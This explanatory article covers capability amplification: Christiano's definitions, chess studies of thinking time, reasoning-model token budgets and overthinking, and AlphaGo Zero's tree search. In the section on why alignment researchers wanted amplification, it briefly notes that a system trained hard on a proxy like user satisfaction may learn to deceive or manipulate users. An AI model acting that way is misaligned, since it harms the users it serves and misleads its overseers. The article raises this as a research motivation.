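# Amplification: making an agent more capable by spending more computation on it

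## What it means to amplify an agent

In artificial intelligence research, amplification means using an existing agent, usually many times and with more computation, to build a process that makes better decisions than the agent makes alone. The agent can be a person or a program. For example, a chess player can spend an hour on a move instead of a minute, a program can play out thousands of continuations before it picks a move, and an AI system can split a job into parts and hand them to copies of itself. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their users or overseers want), described the general idea in 2016 as "capability amplification". He had earlier called it "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification", but dropped both names because they were too broad.

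The idea was mostly theoretical then, but it now accounts for a good part of how developers make their systems more capable. For about a decade, they relied mainly on larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) attributes a growing share of the progress since January 2025 to further training after the main run and to extra computation when the system is used.

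### Policies, base agents and amplified agents

Christiano defines amplification in terms of policies. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does or answers. A language model has a policy, since it turns a text into a reply, and so does a person who has an hour to answer a question. The capability amplification problem is to use one policy, A, to implement a better policy, A⁺. A is called the base agent, and A⁺ is the amplified agent, the whole process made up of the base agent, the repeated calls to it and whatever organises them.

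From the outside, A⁺ behaves like any other agent. It receives an observation, returns an action, and then receives the next observation. In between, the process may start any number of agents that run A, exchange messages with them and copy them. The people who run the process may also think about the problem themselves. Christiano set a time limit, one day in his illustration, and assumed that A takes one second per episode, so the process could run A 86,400 times in sequence. After the day is over, the process returns an empty action to every observation. One way A⁺ can be better than A is therefore by handling a longer series of observations.

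"Better" refers to the quality of an agent's decisions, regardless of how much computation it uses. In Christiano's ordering, one policy ranks at least as high as another if we would be at least as happy with it in any situation that we expect might come up in practice. He assumed that A⁺ would use far more computation than A, so any gain counts, however inefficiently it is achieved. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of ten agents that together do 10% better than one, which would be an absurd way to organise staff but is enough for amplification. The standard is still demanding, because "any situation" rules out a process that solves harder problems but starts to fail on easy ones. Experiments usually report an average score over a set of tasks, which can rise even if the method fails some tasks that the base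 agent got right.

In Christiano's example, a person has twenty seconds to answer one question with the help of a question-answering system, A. The question is whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The person first asks A directly, and A answers "I don't know." The person then asks a smaller question, how to quantify solubility in water, and A answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, and A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt (2,000 divided by 360 is 5.6). This conclusion is A⁺'s answer, because A⁺'s answer is defined as whatever the person concludes before the time runs out.

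A supplied one method of measurement and two quantities. The person saw that the comparison needed a measure, turned the measure into a pair of matching questions, put both masses in the same unit and compared them. All the chemistry came from A. It could already produce every fact the answer required, and only failed to combine them in a single call.

A human did all the planning, though, so the example is no evidence that A could have thought of the three questions itself. A⁺ clearly improves on A, but whether it improves on the person working alone depends on what that person knew, since a chemist would have answered without A. Christiano's limiting case is the trivial policy ∅, which returns an empty action to everything. Its amplification ∅⁺ is what people can build from scratch in the time allowed, and it beats ∅ with no help from ∅. Finding out whether a base agent contributed anything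 therefore requires comparing A⁺ with the unaided person as well as with A.

The process also inherits A's mistakes. If A had given 3,600 grams for salt, the person would have named salt just as confidently. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of an agent that goes wrong 1% of the time. A process that needs ten of the agent's decisions to be right then fails 9.6% of the time. The chapter therefore distinguishes reliability amplification, which lowers the failure rate, from capability amplification. One method is to run the same agent several times independently and take the most common answer, a majority vote. A process can become more capable but less reliable, and it is then unclear under Christiano's ordering whether it has improved.

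### Three standard examples

The most familiar way to amplify an agent is to give it more time. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the non-profit Ought, starts with a human worker who has 15 minutes. Alone, the worker can solve only problems that take a person 15 minutes or less. But one can also call a series of workers, giving each the problem, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer. The total time spent on the problem then grows with every call, although nobody works for longer than 15 minutes.

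For a language model, the nearest thing to time is text. Language models read and write tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of longer ones, and every token takes computation. Researchers call the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it, inference compute, and they often measure it in tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count everything the model under test reads and writes, including its reasoning before an answer. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they allowed 10 million tokens per attempt, compared with the publicly reported limit of 1 million. A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows on a small scale what the extra text is for. It describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays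 dry until it drowns. A model that answered at once said a sugar cube, while a model that first wrote out its reasoning tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on a coffee bean.

A model's context window is the most text it can process at one time. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) attributes this limit to the fact that these models compute a relation between every pair of tokens, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. It gives GPT-5's window as 400,000 tokens, with 272,000 for reading and 128,000 for writing. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) instead defines the window as only what the model reads, and adds that reasoning gets worse as the text gets longer, so the useful part of the window is often much smaller than its nominal size. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the usual window of leading models at roughly 256,000 tokens or more.

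The window limits a single call to the base agent, but it doesn't limit the amplified agent, provided that something carries the work from one call to the next. The smallest window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens, a fiftieth of the FrontierMath budget. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, their software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. Ought's workers leave notes for the same reason, and both methods risk losing information that the next call or worker needs.

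The second standard example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which Christiano discussed in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017). The program learns two functions of the board position. The function p predicts which move the program will eventually choose, and v is a value function, which estimates how good a position is, here by predicting who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search rather than playing the move p rates highest. The search grows a tree of possible moves, using p and v as guides, and spends most of its effort on the branches that look best so far. The pair (p, v) is the base agent, the search is the amplification, and the resource is simulated moves. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) likens the pair to a player's raw intuition and the search to deliberate reasoning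 many moves ahead. The process works without human involvement because the rules of Go fully determine what follows from each move and who has won at the end.

In the third example, the agent delegates. Ought's *Amplification*, a page of its programming guide, describes agents that call copies of themselves to help answer a question or make a decision. The copy that divides the task and combines the results is the orchestrator, and a copy that handles one part is a subagent. The extra computation goes into these calls. Ought's taxonomy illustrates the idea with a worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019. The worker asks one copy for 300 times 5,019, which is 1,505,700, and another for 50 times 5,019, which is 250,950. A third copy adds these two numbers and one more 5,019, and the worker returns 1,761,669. Unlike in the salt and sugar example, the worker who splits the problem is the same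 kind of agent as the workers who answer, so the base agent now does the planning too, and each subagent may split its own part further.

These examples overlap. A chain of workers who pass on notes is a form of delegation in which each worker hands the entire remaining problem to the next. Christiano and colleagues point out that copies can also run one after another, which suits work that does not divide into parallel parts and that human teams therefore find hard to share.

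### Who directs the process

In a summary of Christiano's scheme, Ajeya Cotra introduced a notation that explicitly includes the human. Amplify(H, A) stands for a human, H, working with many copies of an AI system, A, and with aids such as external memory. In her example, H is a personal assistant who asks one copy to find the best time for a client's recurring team meetings, another to handle the lunch order, and another to handle the client's budget. Each copy does its part about as well as H would with more time, and H combines the results. Amplify(H, A) takes much more time and money per decision than A alone, but Cotra claims its decisions are much better than A's and better than those H would make without help.

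Cotra contrasts this with AlphaGo Zero, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, a fixed algorithm that runs the same way for every position. It is clear why the search improves on the first guess: it looks deeper into the tree. Amplify(H, A) is an interactive process in which human decisions determine what happens next, and H may handle two similar questions quite differently. So there is no comparable account of why it should work in every case. Her evidence is a comparison with organisations, where a chief executive with a large staff gets far more done than one person could.

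Christiano and colleagues made the interactive version precise enough to program. They write it Amplify^H(X), where H is the human and X is the AI system. H receives a question Q and states a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and X returns an answer A₁. After k rounds of this, with k fixed in advance, H gives a final answer A. The record of one run is the sequence (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). Only H decides what to ask and how to combine the replies. The process needs a human because nothing outside it defines a good answer. The rules of Go determine a winner, but comparing two designs for a public transit system requires value judgements about how to weigh cost against the needs of different groups of passengers. In this scheme, H makes those judgements when combining the subanswers.

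In their early experiments, however, no human took part. A fixed, hand-coded algorithm split up the tasks, instead of the human who directs the process in Cotra's description. The tasks were artificial puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and the paper states that the results do not address whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

Later writers shorten the notation and sometimes change its meaning. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to a model M, which is Cotra's idea with the H left implicit. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of future AI development by a group of forecasters, uses Amp(M0) for a model given more resources, with no human involved. The model may think for longer, run as many parallel copies, or both, with an equally intensive process to pick out the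 best results. Arguments about a person with assistants do not automatically apply to a model working alone, even when the symbols are almost the same.

### Where amplification ends

A developer can also make an AI system more capable by training a larger model, training the same model on new data, or connecting it to a search engine. Strictly speaking, none of these is amplification, because each changes either the agent or the information available to it. *Context Scaling* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of scaling in a way that can be applied to an experiment. Decision-time scaling, which is amplification in the strict sense, varies the inference compute per decision while the model and the outside evidence stay fixed. Context scaling spends resources on the information itself, through retrieval, memory, tools or observation.

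A developer spends computation on a training run once, and every later answer benefits. Amplification spends extra computation on each question (inference compute), and the user can choose how much. An essay from Forethought gives the example of spending 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on an easy one, a choice that a larger model does not offer. Training compute and inference compute can replace each other to some extent. The essay suggests a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in compute for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 is 26.8. This was a rough estimate from early 2025, and the essay warned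 that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference compute does not help.

Christiano's definition is looser than the strict one because the person answering the question may use A or any other available tool. When he describes repeated amplification, H stands for a human together with every tool other than A. With a chemistry handbook, the person in the salt and sugar example could look up both figures and answer correctly without ever calling A. The result would satisfy the definition but give no information about A. *AI 2027* likewise lists tool use alongside longer thinking and consulting other AIs, and CeSIA goes further and counts pooling several human experts.

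In current systems, amplification is hard to separate from giving a model tools. Developers build software around a model, known as scaffolding, which both organises the repeated calls and connects the model to its tools. McFadyen and colleagues let the models run code during their programming and mathematics tests. A model with a larger budget could therefore reason for longer and also run more code, so some of the gain from the budget may have come from what the code returned. Amplification is also hard to separate from training when models are trained to reason at length. The training changes the base agent, and letting the changed agent write more before it answers is amplification. A comparison between such a model and an older one that answers at once includes both effects.

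The strict sense of amplification is more useful for working out what caused a gain. It requires a base agent with the same model, tools and information as the amplified agent, so that the two differ only in how much computation goes into each decision. Someone trying to build a system that works has no reason to be this strict, and neither did Christiano, who wanted the best policy he could define.

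### Why alignment researchers wanted it

Amplification appealed to alignment researchers as a way to specify what a very capable system should do. Christiano had found problems with the obvious alternatives. A system that imitates people will not improve on them, and one that only takes actions that look good to people is limited by their judgement. A simple goal, such as keeping a bridge from falling down, leaves out nearly everything else that people care about, and stating their goals in full would be a huge project. Christiano and colleagues add that some tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can neither demonstrate the right behaviour nor judge it. Designers then use a substitute measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system trained hard to raise it may learn to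 deceive or manipulate users. With amplification, designers need only a way to get from the present policy to a somewhat better one, and a person who consults copies of the present agent may be able to manage that. If developers can train a new agent to imitate the result (a step called distillation), they can repeat the process from a higher level, as long as the amplified agent keeps the aims of its base and the procedure meets no obstruction, a dividing line that it cannot cross. Christiano saw two advantages over the original problem: there is a weaker policy to start from, and the process may be extremely inefficient. The first helps little by itself, since anyone who could efficiently amplify every weak policy could begin with a network of random weights and repeat the step until the whole problem was solved. Most of the hope therefore comes from the fact that the process can be slow.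 Christiano acknowledged that even this might not be enough, and that capability amplification could turn out to be the original problem in other words.

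## Giving one thinker more time, human or model

The simplest way to amplify an agent is to give it more time. The base agent, whether a person or a language model, does all the work itself, so nobody has to divide the task or combine answers. How much the extra time helps depends on what the agent can do with it and whether the agent can tell when to stop.

### What a thinker does with extra time

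Few people can multiply 351 by 5,019 in their heads, because they would have to remember that 300 times 5,019 is 1,505,700 while working out 50 times 5,019. With a pencil and a few minutes, most adults can do it. The pencil lets them write down the result of one part and forget it until they need it, so a task too big for their memory becomes a series of tasks that fit, even though they know no more arithmetic than before.

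A person can also use the extra time to check the answer. The product should be close to 350 times 5,000, or 1,750,000, so an answer of 176,166 must be missing a digit. This estimate takes a few seconds and catches large mistakes, but not a wrong final digit. To catch that, the person has to redo the multiplication, preferably by a different method to avoid repeating the same mistake.

On a problem with no set method, a thinker spends much of the time looking for alternatives, such as another chess move or another line of proof. Suppose that each attempt has a 30% chance of producing the right idea, and that the thinker always recognises the right idea when it appears. The chance of success after n attempts is then 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or 30%, 51%, 66%, 76% and 83% after one to five attempts. The second attempt adds 21 percentage points and the fifth adds only 7. Returns diminish even though the thinker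 never tires, because a later attempt only matters if all the earlier ones failed.

Real thinkers usually do worse than this calculation predicts. It treats the attempts as independent, but someone who has misread the question will probably misread it again. It also assumes that thinkers always recognize a right answer, but people sometimes talk themselves out of one. The measurements below show both problems in people and in models.

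Christiano's description of this process applies to both humans and models. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he suggests that the base agent could be a policy that updates a "cognitive workspace", and that applying it many times would amount to thinking longer. Each time, the base agent takes only one short step, in which it reads the workspace, decides what to do next and writes down the result. In the multiplication example, the sheet of paper is the workspace and the whole session is the amplified agent.

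Amplification in the strict sense holds the thinker's information fixed, as when someone thinks about a question for an hour in an empty room. A week of work on the same question is not amplification in this sense, because people can also read, run experiments and talk to colleagues, which gives them new information. Chess is convenient for measuring the value of thought alone, since both players can see the whole position and may not look anything up.

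### Chess players under short and long time limits

Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, describe a laboratory study by Moxley and colleagues in which chess players had five minutes per position and thought aloud before choosing a move. A chess program then graded the first move they mentioned and the move they chose. The final moves were better, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players, whose ratings averaged 2194 on a scale where grandmasters are above 2500, kept their first idea in 73% of the easy positions but only 22% of the difficult ones. For the weaker players, whose ratings averaged 1836, the figures were 50% and 25%.

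Vidulich and Tsang studied much stronger players, 20 grandmasters who played at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1998 and 1999 under two time limits. The standard games allowed an average of three minutes per move, and the fast (blitz) games allowed 7.5 seconds. The researchers compared 104 pairs of games, each pair between the same two opponents. A chess program calculated how many pawns worse each move was than the best move available.

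| | Standard (3 minutes a move) | Blitz (7.5 seconds a move) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves worse than the best one | 20% | 27% |
| Average loss on those moves | 0.98 pawns | 1.45 pawns |
| Average loss over all moves | 0.20 pawns | 0.38 pawns |

Giving the players 24 times as much thinking time roughly halved their average loss. Eighteen of the 20 players had a higher loss in blitz. They faced the same opponents both times, so it is hard to attribute the gap to anything but time.

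The results imply diminishing returns, though two time limits are not enough to draw a curve. Going from 7.5 seconds to three minutes per move reduced the players' average loss by 0.18 pawns per move, to 0.20. A further 24-fold increase, to 72 minutes per move, could reduce it by at most the remaining 0.20 pawns, because the loss can't fall below zero. Per second of extra thought, the second increase would therefore reduce the loss by at most about a twentieth as much as the first.

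Older research seems to show that thinking time hardly matters. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared players' results in blitz tournaments with their overall ratings. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in rating (a correlation of 0.9), although blitz gives players less than 5% of the normal time. Burns took this as evidence that differences in skill come largely from fast processes, such as recognising familiar patterns.

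But a correlation compares players with one another, so it can be high even if everyone plays much worse in blitz. If every player lost exactly twice as much per move, the correlation would be perfect. Burns's result is therefore compatible with Vidulich and Tsang's. Vidulich and Tsang compared the same agent with and without extra time, which is the more important comparison for amplification. Burns's result adds that the players who are better at fast chess are mostly also better at slow chess, so extra time does not make up for a weak base agent if stronger agents get the same time.

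A similar dispute concerns Garry Kasparov's games against several strong opponents at once, in which he had much less time per move than in a tournament. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, described the drop in his playing strength as slight. Vidulich and Tsang give his ratings as 2750 in normal play and 2646 in these games. Critics of this description noted that such a drop would have taken the world's strongest player to around tenth place at the time. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 104 points above an opponent would score about 65% against them.

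Studies of how long chess players choose to think give a misleading picture of what thinking does. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves by professionals and found that slower moves were worse. In games with at least two hours per player, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the best move. But the players probably spent longer on positions they found hard, where people make more mistakes, so this doesn't show that they should have hurried. The researchers controlled for the time left on the clock, how much a chess program had to search and how close the two best moves were, which reduced the figure only to 1.8 points. Those measures may miss much of what makes a position hard for a person. In the same data, players with more time left on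 their clocks chose better moves.

Vidulich and Tsang found the same pattern in the world championship matches of seven champions. Moves that took less than a minute were generally better than slower ones. The exception was just before move 40, which players had to complete before their time ran out or lose the game. They had to move fast there, and their fast moves became much worse. To measure the value of extra time, a researcher therefore has to set the time limit, because how long thinkers choose to spend depends on how hard the problem is.

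Chess players seem to choose sensibly when to think longer. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues studied more than 12 million online games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025). For each position, they measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in quality between a chess program's choice after a very shallow search and its choice after a deep one. Players spent longer where this benefit was larger, and the relationship was stronger among better players. An extra minute may therefore help a great deal in one position and not at all in the next, which an average return per minute doesn't show. Part of being good at chess is knowing when more thought will help.

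### Asking the same person twice

A chess player can use extra time to calculate new variations, but someone estimating a number has much less to calculate, so it is less obvious that a second attempt would help. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked them for a second, different guess, half of them immediately and half three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The gain from an immediate second guess was about a tenth of the gain from averaging with another person's guess, and the gain after three weeks was about a third.

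A simple formula shows why the gains are small and why waiting helps. Let σ² be the average squared error of one guess, and let r be the correlation between the errors of two guesses by the same person. The average of n guesses has an expected squared error of σ²(r + (1 − r)/n). If r is 0.8, a second guess lowers the error by 10%, and no number of further guesses can lower it by more than 20%. The remaining 80% comes from whatever the person gets wrong every time. Waiting probably helps because people partly forget their first guess and draw on different memories, which lowers r. Three weeks also gives them a chance to learn something relevant, so the delayed gain may not come from thought alone. The same limit applies to a majority vote among repeated answers from one model.

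### How a reasoning model uses more tokens

A language model can work out only so much at once, because it produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed series of layers. If it has to answer immediately, it must produce the first token of the answer in a single pass. If it can first write intermediate tokens z₁, z₂, …, z_T, it produces z₁ from the question x, then z₂ from x and z₁, and so on, until it produces the answer from x and all T intermediate tokens. It can therefore use a partial product hundreds of tokens after writing it down, as a person can use a number written on a sheet of paper.

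Researchers call this written-out reasoning a chain of thought. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. As on paper, a wrong number stays in the chain of thought, and the model keeps using it unless it notes the mistake there.

A longer chain of thought gives a model more reasoning steps. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists other budgets that a user can raise without changing the model, such as the number of samples, rounds of checking or tool calls, or the depth of a search.

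To measure the effect of thinking length, researchers have to control it, for the same reason as in chess. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced a method called budget forcing. If the model tries to finish early, the software adds "Wait" to its reasoning, and the model continues. If the model reaches the token limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. Their model solved 57% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, using an average of 7,320 thinking tokens. They also measured the slope of accuracy against tokens. If the slope stayed positive, the method would eventually solve every problem, but all the methods they investigated either levelled off or ran into other limits, such as the context window.

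In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) applied budget forcing to two open models from early 2025, using 60 AIME problems and budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They report that the stronger model, a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, had an accuracy of 37.8% at 2,000 tokens, 46.5% at 4,000, 53.8% at 8,000, a peak of 55.8% at 12,000, and 54.9% at 16,000. Doubling the budget from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added 8.7 points, the next doubling added 7.3, and the last added 1.1.

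The flattening is plausible, but I would not lean on these exact numbers, and especially not on the fall at the end.

One deterministic run over 60 problems can only produce accuracies in steps of 1.67 points, and most of the reported figures do not fit those steps. For example, the fall from 55.8% to 54.9% equals about half a problem. Zhou and colleagues also count 79 changes from a right answer to a wrong one beyond 12,000 tokens, and 24 in the other direction. That would be a net loss of 55 right answers, but the model had only about 33.

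Longer reasoning can't make up for everything that a model lacks. In *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, Snell (2026) trained a model from Google's PaLM 2 family, now several generations old, to revise its own answers. On average, accuracy rose gradually with each revision, even beyond the four covered in training. But extra computation at the time of use helped most on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Snell found that using the computation to pretrain a larger model was more effective. This fits the salt and sugar example, in which the base agent already had every fact and only failed to combine them. Extra steps can't combine facts or methods that the model doesn't have.

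*A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) found no universal formula for the gains from computation at the time of use, comparable to the scaling laws that predict how a model improves with more training computation. The methods work in too many different ways, and the results depend on the difficulty of the question, the accuracy of any feedback and the settings for generating text.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

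A thinker who keeps revising can lose a right answer as well as find one. Suppose each round of revision turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability a, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability b. After many rounds, accuracy settles at a/(a + b), whatever the starting accuracy. With a = 20% and b = 5%, it settles at 80%, so a model that starts at 30% on hard questions gains 50 points, while one that starts at 95% on easy questions loses 15. In practice, a and b differ between questions and can change as the text gets longer, so accuracy over a mixed set of questions may rise first and fall later.

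In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for right answers that models reached and then lost, mostly in small models that handle both images and text. They cut each chain of thought after every step, made the model answer from that point, and noted when the right answer first appeared. They called it harmful overthinking when the model reached the right answer but finished with a wrong one, and verbose overthinking when it kept the right answer but went on writing.

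One of the models, VL-Rethinker, scored 70.5% on a set of visual mathematics questions when it had to answer immediately, and 73.0% with its full reasoning. It would have scored 84.9% if it had always stopped at the first right answer. Reasoning raised its score by 2.5 points overall, but on 11.9% of the questions the model reached the right answer and then changed to a wrong one. Reasoning helped far more on another set, where the model R1-VL went from 26.2% to 52.8%, though it too could have scored higher, at 68.5%, by stopping at the right moment.

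No real system could get all of this gain, because it would need the right answers to know when to stop. The method may also give the models too much credit. If a model wavers between two answers, it will probably land on the right one at some point without a good reason to prefer it. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the explanation, since harmful overthinking was more common on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where lucky hits are easier. This is a good argument against blind guessing, but it doesn't rule out wavering between two answers the model has worked out.

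Methods that end the reasoning early cut verbose overthinking by up to half, but they did not reduce harmful overthinking. It is hard to know which answer to keep. In 4,842 chains of thought that reached a right answer and then lost it, the errors were mostly faulty logic and new misreadings of the image, and few were calculation errors.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, reads up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then has to say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but was right only 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. In its chains of thought, it tried to find a use for every piece of information in the prompt, which is often a good habit but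 here meant trying to use the irrelevant statements too.

Other questions imitated famous puzzles. One gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often started on the well-known solution to the birthday paradox instead of answering "one". When the researchers set the reasoning budget, adding irrelevant statements to these questions tended to raise accuracy, probably because it made the puzzle harder to recognise.

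Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grade. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions got worse. They depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but were weaker predictors. Showing the model a few other students along with their grades largely corrected this.

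Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose weaknesses, and they found no such fall in accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. Their results also depended on how they varied the length of the reasoning. They either asked the model for a shorter or longer chain of thought, or let the model decide, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Accuracy fell more steeply when the model decided. With five irrelevant statements in the fruit task, R1's accuracy dropped from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but it showed no comparable drop when the researchers requested a length. On logic puzzles, models that chose their own length generally did worse in their longer answers, while the results with requested lengths were mixed.

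The second set-up has the same problem as the data on how long chess players choose to think. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but not differences between attempts. An attempt may run long because the model took a wrong turn early and is struggling, so a long wrong answer doesn't show that the length caused the error. The review *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that wrong answers often come with longer chains of thought than right ones, and another review, *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), notes that shorter answers are more accurate on average. For the same reason, neither finding shows that a model would do better if it were cut short. The stronger evidence that longer thinking does harm comes from experiments that set the budget, such as the fruit task with Claude Opus 4.

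These experiments also covered a narrow range of budgets and models. Gema and colleagues used up to about 16,000 reasoning tokens, with models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. In 2026, McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million tokens, about 600 times as many, for one attempt at a FrontierMath problem. The falls are best read as weaknesses of particular models on particular tasks, not as evidence of a length beyond which reasoning stops being useful.

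### From minutes of thought to days of work

Someone with days to think can prepare before the question arrives. Snell tested a version of this with language models and calls it sleep-time compute. The model gets the background material in advance, works out what is likely to be useful and saves the results as notes. When the question comes, it can reach similar accuracy with far fewer tokens, so the user waits less. Ordinary long reasoning makes the user wait because the model writes tokens one at a time, each depending on the ones before it.

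Preparation takes less computation per question when several questions concern the same material, because the model can prepare once for all of them. It also helps more when the question is easy to predict from the material. On a set of programming tasks, preparation improved results when the model had little computation left for the question itself, but with more computation available, the model did better by doing all its reasoning after seeing the question. The notes come only from the model and the material it received, so this is still amplification in the strict sense, even though some of the computation happens before the question arrives.

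Most long projects do bring in new information. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, compared people and AI agents on such work in *RE-Bench* (2024). The benchmark has seven research engineering tasks in machine learning, such as making code run faster on a graphics processor. The human experts and the AI agents worked in the same environments, where they could write code, run it and see how well it did. The starting solution scored 0 and a good reference solution scored 1.

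With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helped them most when time was short, but the experts gained more from each additional hour.

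METR spread the 32 hours over several separate attempts rather than having one person or agent work on a problem for the whole time. The 32-hour figures therefore partly measure the value of trying several times and keeping the best result, which works well when the environment provides a score. The comparison also can't separate the effect of more thinking from the effect of more information, since the person or agent learned something new from every run of the code. And because it tested models from late 2024, the crossover at around eight hours is weak evidence about present systems. The design of *RE-Bench* is still useful because it compares agents with experts at several time budgets. The agents looked far better than the experts at two hours and far worse at 32, so a comparison at either budget alone would have been misleading.

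## Searching a tree of possible moves

In a tree search, a fixed algorithm decides what to consider next, whereas a person with more time makes that decision themselves. The base agent only gives a quick judgement of one position at a time. The best-documented case is AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives its full search algorithm and reports how well the program plays without search.

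### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

The program builds a tree in which each node is a board position and each branch is a legal move. At the start, the tree contains only the current position. For every move a in a position s, the program stores three numbers. The prior P(s,a) is the probability that the base agent gives the move at first sight. The visit count N(s,a) is how often the search has tried the move so far. The value Q(s,a) is the average of all the evaluations that resulted from trying it. Each simulation adds one position to the tree:

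1. Select: starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score (defined below), then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches a position that it has not evaluated yet.
2. Expand: it adds a branch to the tree for each legal move in that position, with zero visits and a value of zero.
3. Evaluate: the neural network reads the position once and returns both the priors for the new branches and v, its estimate of who will win.
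4. Back up: the program goes back along the path it followed, adds one visit to every move on it, and includes v in each move's average.

The same network plays both sides. On the opponent's turns, the program scores positions from the opponent's point of view, so the search favors the replies that are worst for the program.

The 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds per move in the program's first training run. In serious play, the program makes the move with the most visits. It keeps the part of the tree below that move and reuses it in the next search.

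Choosing a move by visits is more reliable than choosing by Q, because a move that the search has tried only once can have a high Q from a single mistaken evaluation. A move collects hundreds of visits only if its Q stays high as the search goes deeper.

The "Monte Carlo" in Monte Carlo tree search refers to the randomness earlier Go programs used to evaluate positions. They played fast, partly random games from a position to the end and counted the wins. AlphaGo Zero replaced these games with a single estimate, v, from its neural network.

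### The selection rule

In the selection step, each move gets the score

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the total is the number of visits to all moves in position s, and c is a constant that the designers tune.

The first term, Q(s,a), favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest is a bonus for moves that the search has not explored much. The bonus is proportional to the prior, so the search begins with moves to which the base agent assigns high probability. Each visit to a move increases the denominator and shrinks that move's bonus. While the search visits other moves, the denominator stays the same but the total number of visits grows, so the bonus slowly rises until the search tries the move. If a move keeps a fixed share of the visits, its bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(total visits), so with enough simulations the choice depends mainly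 on Q. A larger c makes the search rely on the priors for longer.

Suppose a position has only two legal moves. The base agent gives move 1 a prior of 0.8 and move 2 a prior of 0.2. Every evaluation after move 1 returns a 0.3 chance of winning, every evaluation after move 2 returns 0.6, and c is 1. Both scores are zero before the first simulation, so we assume the program starts with move 1.

For the first eight simulations, the program tries only move 1. Move 1 then has a score of 0.3 + 0.8 × √8 / 9 = 0.551, while move 2, still untried, has 0 + 0.2 × √8 / 1 = 0.566. So the ninth simulation tries move 2 and returns 0.6, and the program tries move 2 again in each of the next ten simulations.

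| Simulations | Visits to move 1 | Visits to move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 17 | 8 | 9 |
| 100 | 24 | 76 |
| 1,600 | 104 | 1,496 |

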